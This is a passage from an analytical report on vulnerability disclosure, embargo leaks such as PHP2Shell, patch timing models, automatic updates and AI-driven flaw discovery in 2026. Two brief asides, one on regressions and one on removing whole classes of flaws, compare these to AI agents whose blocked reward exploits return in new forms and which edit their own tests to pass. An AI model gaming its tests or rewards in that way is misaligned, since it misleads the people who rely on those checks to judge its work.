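If a vague hint is enough to find the flaw, and hints leak ten times as often, the chance that the embargo fails is about 95%. These rates are invented, but they show why an embargo that could withstand occasional hints may fail once a hint is enough. Projects can tell fewer organizations or shorten the embargo, but either leaves fewer distributors ready on release day.

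### PHP2Shell, from discovery to patch

The PHP2Shell embargo of 2026 included close to 100 vendors. It followed Calif's report of a working attack on August 11, twelve days into its audit of PHP. According to the PHP Foundation, Wiz and OpenAI submitted further ways to attack the flaw on August 24 and September 18, while the PHP team worked on the fix.

On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-to-run software packages, that something was coming in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarizes chief executive Dan Lorenc's account of what happened next. Chainguard found the same flaw that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP. Some of its findings matched the full details it received the next day. If this account is right, a hint that named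 only the software shortened the search to one night.

The CVE identifiers began leaking at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, October 20. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and, in the Foundation's view, sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21, but could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. In its advance notice, quoted by Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, the project kept open the option of releasing earlier if details became public or attacks appeared.

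Chainguard published packages containing the fix at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the planned time. Lorenc defended the early release, saying that several security vendors had confirmed exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts. The Foundation also objected that attackers could now study the fix in compiled form while other PHP users were still waiting for it.

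Six hours would have been enough time for the PaperCut attacker. But no published evidence shows that anyone used Chainguard's packages to attack PHP, and some attempts began before the packages appeared.

### Attempts and break-ins

Sources give different start dates for the exploitation of PHP2Shell, mainly because they count different events. Some count attempts, which are requests that look designed to trigger the flaw, while others count break-ins, in which the attacker's code runs on the server. Many honeypots can record only attempts, because they imitate a PHP server without running real PHP.

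Amazon recorded the earliest known attempt, which came from an anonymized address, according to a statement collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of the flaw. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) gives two later dates from OffSeq's own honeypots, one for each kind of suspicious request. The first confirmed successful attacks were reported by Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity and runs his own honeypots, and by the security company Dream, which found compromised servers.

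| Date (UTC) | Observer | Event | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon | One attempt on a honeypot | Unknown |
| October 20, 21:57 | OffSeq | Large requests that fit the memory flaw | The decoys could not show this, and the match is uncertain |
| October 21, from about 02:00 | Amazon | Attempts by what seemed to be several attackers | Unclear |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP project | Planned time of the patch | |
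| October 21, 16:21 | OffSeq | First requests using a feature that both flaws involve | The decoys could not show this |
| October 24 | Karimi | Evidence of code running on a honeypot | Yes, on a decoy |
| October 25 | Dream | Discovery of 25 compromised servers | Yes, on real systems |
| October 28 | GreyNoise | First success on one of its own sensors | Yes, on a decoy |

The first confirmed break-in on a decoy therefore came about three days after the patch and a week after the earliest known attempt. Dream found evidence of break-ins on real systems on October 25, so those attacks happened on or before that date. GreyNoise's date would give a time to exploit of seven days, but it is too late to be the date of the first successful break-in anywhere.

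Dream described an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI and combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of the servers, some of which belonged to an environment linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, apparently in the same campaign. That report came out on October 28, so SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* could still say on October 26 that there were no publicly known victims.

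The number of attempts was a poor guide to the number of victims. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the day after the patch, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. By October 26, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Karimi's honeypots recorded 35 successes, but his server configuration made the attack easier. One possible explanation for the failures is that requests from other visitors to a busy server disturb the memory layout that the attack depends on.

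Studying the patch could show an attacker where the flaw was, but exploiting it was still difficult. That difficulty may be temporary. According to SC Media UK, the security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive says works on standard, busy production servers. If others build one, many owners will remain exposed, since one estimate Greig cites suggests that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched.

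### Incomplete fixes, variants and regressions

An incomplete fix blocks some ways of exploiting a flaw and leaves others open. A variant is a new flaw closely related to one already patched. It may be left over from an incomplete fix, or it may be the same mistake elsewhere in the code. A regression is the loss of something that used to work. In security, the term often means that a later change to the program has reopened an old flaw, but a patch can also cause a regression by breaking an ordinary feature.

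Two days after PHP2Shell made headlines, PHP disclosed another flaw in the code that tracks file uploads, which was also involved in one of the original flaws. The maintainers, quoted in Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), said the fix could wait for the regular update cycle because the flaw required unusual settings. That update came four weeks after the first patches and fixed seven critical flaws. One of them was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). On November 23, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* described a flaw that attackers could use when PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's session data.

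*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the security fixes failed to close the flaw completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. The 7% is probably too low, because an incomplete fix is counted as complete until someone finds what it missed. Li and Paxson also found that fixes often appeared in a project's public code weeks or months before the flaw was disclosed, which gives attackers who watch the code a head start even without a leak.

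Variants make up a much larger share of the flaws that attackers exploit. Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws, found that 6 of the 24 zero-days discovered in use in 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 were variants of previously patched flaws. In Google's review of the full year, 17 of 41 (41%) were variants of previously reported flaws.

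These percentages are consistent with the 7% because they have different denominators. Li and Paxson counted patches, most of which attackers never try to get around, while Google counted flaws that attackers chose to use. A small share of bad patches can lead to many zero-days if attackers look for them, and attackers can use an old flaw as a starting point. Google's definition also covers similar mistakes in other parts of the code, which Li and Paxson would not count as incomplete fixes.

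Project Zero describes one Windows flaw and one Chrome browser flaw where the developers blocked the known exploit's route but did not fix the underlying cause, so attackers reached the same flaw by another route. In Apple's WebKit browser engine, programmers fixed a flaw in 2013 and reopened it in 2016 while reorganizing the code, and attackers were using it by early 2022. A regression test, which reruns the old attack after every change, can catch a flaw that comes back in the same form. It is less useful against a variant that needs a different input, and blocked reward exploits can likewise return in new forms.

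Log4j, which many Java programs use to record their activity, needed four releases in December 2021. The original flaw, known as Log4Shell, let an attacker run code by getting a program to record specially written text. Version 2.15.0 restricted the feature responsible, but the fix was incomplete in some configurations. Version 2.16.0, released on December 13, removed part of the feature and disabled another part by default. Version 2.17.0, released within days, fixed a flaw that could crash programs. Version 2.17.1, released at the end of the month, fixed another way for an attacker to run code, which required control of Log4j's configuration.

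The later flaws were harder to exploit or did less damage in most installations, so the first fix still removed much of the danger. But an organization that wanted every fix had to find and update the same component four times in about three weeks. Time-to-fix figures can miss this extra work because they usually count only the time to the first patch. Proxy repair, too, should be measured by the time it takes to close a flaw for good.

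### When to install a patch that may be faulty

Owners have a reason to wait before installing a patch, because it may be faulty. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modeled how this risk trades off against the risk of a break-in. The risk from a faulty patch falls over time as other users discover problems and the maker corrects them, while the risk of a break-in rises as more attackers obtain an exploit. Using data on past patches and their corrections, they found that the best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release.

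A simple version of the model shows how faster exploitation changes this advice. Let b be the chance that a patch is faulty, F the cost of installing a faulty one, and r the daily rate at which makers correct faults. Let a be the number of days from the patch to the first attacks, h the daily chance of a break-in after that, and C its cost. For an owner who installs the patch on day t, after attacks have begun, the expected cost is approximately

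b × F × e^(−rt) + h × C × (t − a).

Before day a there is no risk of a break-in, so waiting is free. After that, another day's wait is worthwhile only while r × b × F × e^(−rt) is greater than h × C. The best day to install is therefore the later of a and

t* = (1/r) × ln(r × b × F / (h × C)),

or the day of the patch if both are zero or negative.

Suppose 5% of patches are faulty, close to Li and Paxson's figure for harmful ones, r is 0.1, and a break-in costs ten times as much as a faulty patch. The best day to install is then:

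| Attacks begin | h = 0.0001 | h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| 7 days after the patch | Day 16 | Day 7 |
| On patch day or earlier | Day 16 | Day 0 |

If attacks start a month after the patch, the owner can wait a month at either attack rate. If they start immediately, waiting is still better when attacks are rare, but not at the higher rate, which is only a tenth of the mild rate in the exposure model. An owner does not know in advance how soon attacks will start (*a*), so news that AI can write exploits within hours is a reason to plan for a small *a*.

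An owner may still reasonably wait to patch if breaking the system would do great harm. If a faulty patch could stop a hospital's equipment, F may be larger than C, and a firewall rule may lower h while staff test the patch. Makers of software that updates itself face a similar choice, because a faulty update can reach every machine at once.

The benefit of waiting also depends on other people installing the patch first, because the maker learns about many of the faults from their complaints. If everyone waited ten days, the patch would be little safer on day ten than on day one. Faster exploitation pushes more owners to install early, which should reveal faults sooner but leaves more systems running the patch when those faults are found.

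## Automatic updates and rapid releases

With automatic updating, a program's maker decides when most users get a patch, so owners don't have to decide each time. This shortens deployment time, which is often the longest part of the defenders' delay.

### How makers removed the user's decision

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, divide an update into four steps on the user's computer. The program discovers that a new version exists, downloads it, installs it and applies it, meaning that the new version starts to run. A user who has to act at one step can delay all the later ones. Makers have removed the need to act in several ways:

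- Background download: the program checks for updates on a schedule and fetches them without asking. In 2009 Chrome checked every five hours. Opera checked once a week, so its users learned of an update about half a week late on average.
- Silent installation: the program installs the new version while the old one keeps running, without asking permission. The old version, with its flaws, stays in use until the next restart.
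- Forced restart: the user gets a deadline. According to Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, companies typically allow three to five days before they force a Windows computer to restart.
- Patching without a restart: Windows "hotpatch" updates take effect as soon as they are installed. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a similar plan for Chrome, which would replace the browser's background processes one after another while it runs.
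- A single copy: people who read their email on a website use a program on the provider's servers. The provider changes it there, and users have the new version when they next load the page.

Even a short wait for a restart can matter. In the exposure model, if attacks begin on patch day and every computer waits four days to restart, attackers compromise 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4) ≈ 4% of them at the mild attack rate and 98% at the intense one.

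### Four browsers in 2009

Duebendorfer and Frei measured how much the update design matters. A browser sends its name and version number with each page request, so they could count versions in the logs of Google's web servers. For the four latest releases of each browser, they tracked the share of daily users who had the new version over the next 21 days. The table gives each browser's best result.

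| Browser | What the user had to do | On the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept the update with one click and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Approve it in Apple's general software updater | 53% |
| Opera | Download and reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions | 24% |

Firefox was ahead of Chrome in getting users updated for the first five days, probably because it prompted them to restart and Chrome did not. Firefox's design would therefore protect more people if an exploit appeared within days of the patch, while Chrome's would protect more if the exploit took weeks. Many of the last 3% of Chrome users still on an old version had apparently not restarted their browser in three weeks. Others used computers that reload the same old copy each time they start, as in some internet cafes.

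The comparison may favor Chrome. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raised the question of bias. People who chose Chrome in its first months may also have been unusually keen on new software. Comparing Safari releases with each other avoids much of this second problem, because the users were largely the same people. When Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system for Safari updates, the highest share of users who had updated after 21 days fell from 53% to 33%.

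An earlier study by the same two researchers and a colleague supports this. They found that default settings and ease of use mostly determined whether people had a patched browser (The Register, 2009), while security warnings had little effect.

### Chrome's shorter intervals

Silent installation can only deliver a patch that the maker has released. Google has repeatedly shortened the time between Chrome releases:

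| From | New versions | Scheduled security updates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | About every 3 months | |
| 2010 | Every 6 weeks | |
| 2020 | Every 6 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
| 2021 | Every 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
| 2023 | Every 4 weeks | Weekly |
| September 2026 | Every 2 weeks | Weekly, with two a week on trial |

Chromium Blog's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010) gave three reasons for releasing Chrome more often, none of them security: to get features to users sooner, to make the schedule predictable, and to spare engineers the rush before a deadline, since an unfinished feature could wait for the next release. Better testing and the two-week security updates later made a four-week cycle practical, according to Chromium Blog's *Speeding up Chrome's release cycle* (2021).

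Chrome's weekly security updates are meant to shorten what Google calls the patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in the public code and reaching ordinary users. Chrome is built from Chromium, an open-source project, so anyone can read a fix during that gap. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) reports that the gap averaged 35 days before the two-week schedule and about 15 days after it. Google expected weekly updates to save another 3.5 days. If fixes become ready at random times and releases come every T days, the average wait for a release is T/2, so going from 14 days to 7 cuts the wait from 7 days to 3.5. Two releases a week would save only about 1.75 days more.

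As the interval shrinks, other delays matter more. Google estimated in July 2026 that it needed one to two days to triage, fix, test and release a patch, and said the wait for users to restart was a significant source of risk. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is pending and no windows are open.

AI has also increased the number of fixes. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives this increase as one reason for Chrome's move to a new version every two weeks.

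### Windows, Apple and WordPress

Microsoft turned hotpatching on by default in May 2026 for eligible Windows computers that organizations manage through its services. Tulip reports that four companies, each with 30,000 to 70,000 devices, reached 90% coverage in half the time without changing their policies. Microsoft questioned the companies itself, and four willing customers may not be typical. Computers still need some restarts, because they must install a periodic baseline update that requires one before they can receive hotpatches.

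Apple's published figures are for a major upgrade, iOS 26, which came out on September 15, 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026), 66% of iPhones in use had it after 150 days. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) gives 79% for June 7, after 265 days. This is slower than Chrome's 97% in three weeks, but Duebendorfer and Frei left major upgrades out of their comparison because users are more reluctant to accept large changes. Apple's figures also don't show how many of the phones on iOS 26 had its latest security patch.

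Apple can release urgent fixes faster through Background Security Improvements, small patches that a device can install automatically between ordinary updates. The first came out on March 17, 2026, and fixed a flaw in WebKit. In August, Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* still listed only that one. These patches work only on the latest system versions, so the March patch was unavailable to at least a fifth of iPhones.

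On July 17, 2026, WordPress released a fix for wp2shell, a flaw that let an outsider run code on a site without logging in. *WordPress Just Patched a Critical Security Flaw* (2026) reports that WordPress forced the update onto affected sites without waiting for their owners to act.

Automatic updating also makes it easier to correct a bad fix. According to WordPress's announcement, it released patches for ten security issues in March 2026, found that some were incomplete, and published the missing parts the next day. Sites with automatic updates needed no extra work, unlike the organizations that had to install each Log4j fix by hand.

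### Less harm or different targets

Attackers may have responded to faster updating by turning to products that update slowly. These include routers, VPN appliances (which let staff connect to an organization's network from outside) and industrial equipment (which an owner may have to shut down to patch). Enterprise products did make up a growing share of zero-days up to 2025, and Tenable's half-life for network appliances was about ten times that for Windows. But attackers have other reasons to prefer such devices, since one router can give access to a whole network and break-ins on these devices are hard to detect. Attacks on them might have increased even if browsers had kept updating slowly.

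Counts of browser zero-days cannot settle this either. If installing updates faster stops n-day attacks, attackers who still want to break into browsers have to use more zero-days, so a rising count could be a sign of success.

A better test would count victims across all products. Suppose attackers compromise 10,000 computers through browsers and 2,000 routers in one year. After browsers begin to update faster, they compromise 4,000 computers through browsers and 5,000 routers a year. If all the new router attacks came from attackers who had switched from browsers, router break-ins replaced half of the 6,000 prevented browser break-ins. If router attacks would have grown by 2,000 anyway, they replaced only 1,000, or a sixth. Judging the benefit of faster updates therefore requires estimating how many routers would have been compromised without the change, and how much more damage a compromised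 router does than a compromised laptop.

Three kinds of records could supply that estimate. Investigators who track particular groups could check whether those that used browser n-days later switched to routers. Changes such as Microsoft's new default have known dates, so a shift in targets caused by these changes should follow those dates, while unrelated growth in router attacks would not. Researchers could also compare break-ins on eligible and ineligible Windows computers. If break-ins fell on eligible computers and stayed level on ineligible ones and on other products, faster patching would have reduced harm. If break-ins rose elsewhere by as much as they fell on eligible computers, faster patching would have moved the attacks.

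Fixing one product faster can also expose users of products that share its code but update later. Many browsers besides Chrome use Chromium's code, and Google does not control when they update. On November 16, 2026, the package tracker for Debian, a version of Linux, listed 303 open security issues in the Chromium package of its stable edition. The first entries were flaws that Google had already fixed in Chrome 157. Attackers could read about those flaws while Debian's users waited for the new package.

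### When the update does the damage

CrowdStrike, a US security company, caused one of the largest computer outages on record with an automatic update. Its Falcon program monitors computers for attacks, using rules that the company sends out frequently. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a file with new rules. One rule used a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so when it tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was written as if the program supplied 21 values.

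CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals and banks. Many of them crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Someone had to start each of these computers in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often after looking up a key to unlock the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days and about 99% after ten.

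Customers could choose to run an older, better-tested version of the Falcon program, but this did not protect them because the rule files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

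Attackers can also use updates to deliver malicious software. In February 2026 the developer of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, disclosed that attackers had broken into the company hosting the editor's website. From June 2025 they redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, which offered malicious software instead of the real update. Users who updated promptly were more likely to receive it. Researchers suspected a Chinese state group. Older versions of the updater did not adequately check that downloads came from the developer, and a version released in December 2025 added stricter checks.

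WordPress responded to this kind of risk by delaying plugin updates. Its directory has more than 78,000 plugins and themes, whose developers could previously send an update to every site immediately. WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced that each new plugin release would wait up to 24 hours before automatic distribution, so that people and an automated reviewer could examine the changes. The delay may also hold back security fixes, and the PaperCut attacker needed less than 24 hours. WordPress expects to shorten the delay.

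### Conditions for fast correction

Software has been fixed fastest where one owner runs it. A company that runs a web service can change it without asking anyone, much as an AI developer can change a model it trains and hosts. PHP's fix, by contrast, depended on many distributors and hosting companies.

Central control of updates can achieve nearly the same result when users run their own copies, as with Chrome and WordPress, but only for copies that can accept the update. Windows computers that do not meet the requirements for hotpatching still need a restart to apply updates, and automatic updates could not deliver the wp2shell fix to sites that blocked them.

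Makers also need an easy way to check that a change is safe. Google tries fixes on users of Chrome's early test versions. Its AI agents also write tests for the fixes, which Google estimates can save weeks of a developer's time. By 2009, its servers could offer an update to a fraction of users first. Frequent releases also help. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, point out that a smaller release is easier to debug because fewer changes could have caused a problem. The owner of a factory controller has no group of volunteers to try fixes first, and testing one may require stopping production.

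If a mistake is easy to reverse, software makers can release updates with less testing. Apple sent an "antipatch" along with each patch in an earlier form of its small security patches, so the device could return to its previous state after a restart. Devices also checked whether certain apps were crashing more often since the patch and, if so, offered to remove it. This kind of reversal requires a device that still starts. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little over an hour but had no way to reach the machines that the file had already disabled.

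## Whether repair uses up the supply of flaws

Fast updates shorten the time in which attackers can use a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it. Whether the fix also makes the next attack harder depends on how many other flaws remain. If there are few, each fix leaves attackers with noticeably fewer ways in and repair can exhaust the supply, but if there are many, attackers who lose one flaw can use another.

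Schneier, in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), asked whether repair uses up the supply of flaws while discussing whether US intelligence agencies should keep flaws secret for their own use. If flaws are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the United States finds will remove few of the ones China has found. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others.

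The security researcher Dan Geer addressed this question in his August 2014 conference keynote, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. In the text, available on Kill Screen, he says that removing one flaw from six is a clear improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy every one on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. Software makers could then fix them, and other countries' secret stockpiles would lose their value. If flaws were plentiful, the purchases would only raise costs for software makers and taxpayers.

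### What one repair is worth

Suppose a program has N flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and attackers have found each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that they hold at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table shows how much a single repair lowers this chance. The probabilities are invented.

| Flaws in the program | Flaw repaired | Chance before | Chance after |
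|---|---|---|---|
| 6, each with q = 10% | Any | 47% | 41% |
| 60, each with q = 10% | Any | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 60, one with q = 50% and the rest with q = 0.1% | The easy one | 53% | 6% |
| 60, one with q = 50% and the rest with q = 0.1% | One of the rest | 53% | 53% |

With 60 equally findable flaws, attackers hold six on average, so losing one hardly matters. Fixing 30 of the 60 only lowers the chance that attackers hold at least one to 96%, and that chance doesn't fall below half until six flaws are left. The early repairs in a long campaign can therefore look useless even if the campaign eventually succeeds.

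When one flaw is easy to find and the others are obscure, repairing it can remove most of the danger, even if the pool of flaws is large. The value of a repair therefore depends on how likely attackers are to know about that flaw, as well as on the number of flaws.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented at a 2004 workshop, questioned whether the search for flaws was worth the effort. Suppose a well-meaning researcher has just found a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers who learn of the flaw break into systems whose owners are slow to install it. Call this harm C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw later. That attacker does some extra harm in secret, C_priv, and the flaw then becomes public and causes C_pub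 as well. Reporting lowers the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 25, p must be above 80%. If automatic updates cut C_pub to 10, p only has to be above 29%. Rescorla also expected that automatic patching would strengthen the case for disclosure, and that the case would be weaker if attackers could quickly turn patches into exploits.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that repair was using up the supply of flaws. If a program has few flaws, people should find new ones less often as it ages, and someone will probably rediscover any given flaw. Rescorla used a US government database to check four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a program, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline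 only for 1999.

Pooling all the data did produce a decline, although Rescorla warned that this method exaggerates it. In that best case, people took an average of 48.6 months to find a flaw, so the chance of finding a given flaw within a year would be 1 − e^(−12/48.6) ≈ 22%. This is about the same as the highest rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues later measured. Even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, most people would prefer to suffer the harm later. Rescorla calculated that, at discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the flaw does 12% to 52% more harm when attackers find it first.

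Rescorla's argument concerns routine reports of familiar kinds of flaws. He thought that research into new kinds of flaws, and into automatic ways of finding flaws and stopping attacks, might well be worthwhile.

The weakest assumption is that people are equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found tended to be bugs others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. If Simon was right, researchers mostly remove flaws that attackers would soon have found, which makes p higher than the pooled data suggest.

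### The decline in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for a decline in reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected the flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched earlier versions of the code to find when programmers had introduced each one. Rescorla's database often omitted older versions that a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were.

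Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the May 1998 version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the dates estimated that reports slowed from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Repair did use up the supply, but slowly, since half of the old flaws that people reported took more than two and a half years to find.

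Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people examined OpenBSD or for how long. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

After the discovery of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 drew attention to OpenSSL, its developers found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known flaws may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding them.

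Later studies found mixed results. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across the projects it examined, though some had strong upward or downward trends.

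Flaws also still survive for a median of more than five years in the Linux kernel data of Przymus and colleagues. This does not show whether flaws are sparse or dense, because a single well-hidden flaw can survive as long as one among thousands.

### How new code refills the supply

Programmers add flaws while others remove them. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws came from code that programmers had added or changed after May 1998. More than a third of the repairs only offset flaws introduced during the study, so the supply fell by at most 87. Shi and colleagues found that recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, so new flaws do not stop appearing on their own.

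Suppose programmers add a flaws a year, and people find and fix a share r of the existing flaws each year. The supply settles where the two balance, at

N = a / r.

If programmers add 60 flaws a year and people fix 20% of the supply each year, the supply settles at 300. Doubling the repair rate to 40% lowers it to 150. In this model, repair can keep the supply small but can never eliminate it while programmers keep adding flaws.

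Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposes that flaws are sparse within a particular program such as Chrome or OpenSSL, so researchers can make it safer by studying it intensively. But there is so much software, and it changes so fast, that the total supply of flaws is effectively inexhaustible.

Program size alone, with no difference in code quality, can produce a gap close to the one between Geer's six and six thousand. The computing magazine ;login: (2019) cites a figure from the security firm Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that density, a 50,000-line program would have five vulnerabilities, and a 40-million-line program, roughly the size of the Linux kernel, would have 4,000.

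### Removing whole classes of flaws

Another way to reduce the supply is to stop programmers from adding a whole class of flaws. The best-known example is memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, or uses memory it has already released. C and C++ allow these mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them, because either the compiler rejects the faulty code or the program stops before it can do harm. A White House report of February 2024, discussed by Shape of Code, described the choice of programming language as central to reducing such flaws at scale.

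Google applied this approach to Android. It left most of the old C and C++ code in place and wrote a growing part of the new code in memory-safe languages. By Google's figures, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. In the supply model, the change of language lowers *a*, and ordinary repair then gradually removes the old flaws. Google therefore got most of the benefit without rewriting the whole system.

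The falling share of memory-safety flaws overstates how far the total supply of flaws fell. Google counted 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 158, so the yearly total fell only from about 293 to 243. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaws once memory-safety ones became harder to find. The change still helped, because memory-safety flaws are often among the most serious.

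Developers of reward proxies have a similar choice. They can penalize each way an agent edits its tests, or prevent all such edits by making the test files read-only.

### What the AI searches of 2026 found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects with its models and published running totals. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the disclosure and patch counts for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for November.

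| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 23 weeks, reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and patched flaws by about 23. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Another 32,879 candidate flaws had not reached maintainers. Because a flaw remains in the supply until someone fixes it, much of the AI search had not yet reduced the supply.

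The people who check and fix the flaws are the bottleneck. Six outside security firms reproduce many of the suspected flaws before anyone reports them, and Anthropic calls this review the slowest step. By May, some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code moved faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

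Some candidates are not real or dangerous flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before review. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they examined, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the dashboard showed 421. The patch count may also be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

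The number of published flaws also rose sharply. Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major software organizations in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI attributes the rise partly to better tools and perhaps also to greater interest in searching for flaws.

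Changes in record-keeping can also inflate CVE counts. The Linux project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and has since issued about ten times as many as others had previously assigned to it. But this change cannot explain the jump in June 2026, which came more than two years later.

Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* takes the AI discoveries as confirmation that vulnerabilities are dense, but the totals do not establish this because they cover a great deal of software. Anthropic's 23,019 candidates in May came from more than 1,000 projects, an average of fewer than 23 per project, including false alarms. This fits Errata Security's view that flaws can be sparse within a program and plentiful overall, though later searches may find many more in the same projects.

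The kinds of flaws the models found also matter for future supply. Of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic listed in November, 65 involved reading or writing outside allotted memory or using memory after its release. Memory-safe languages would have prevented most of these. Many of the scanned projects use C or C++, so the proportion of memory flaws would be lower for software in general.

### Whether repeated searches find less

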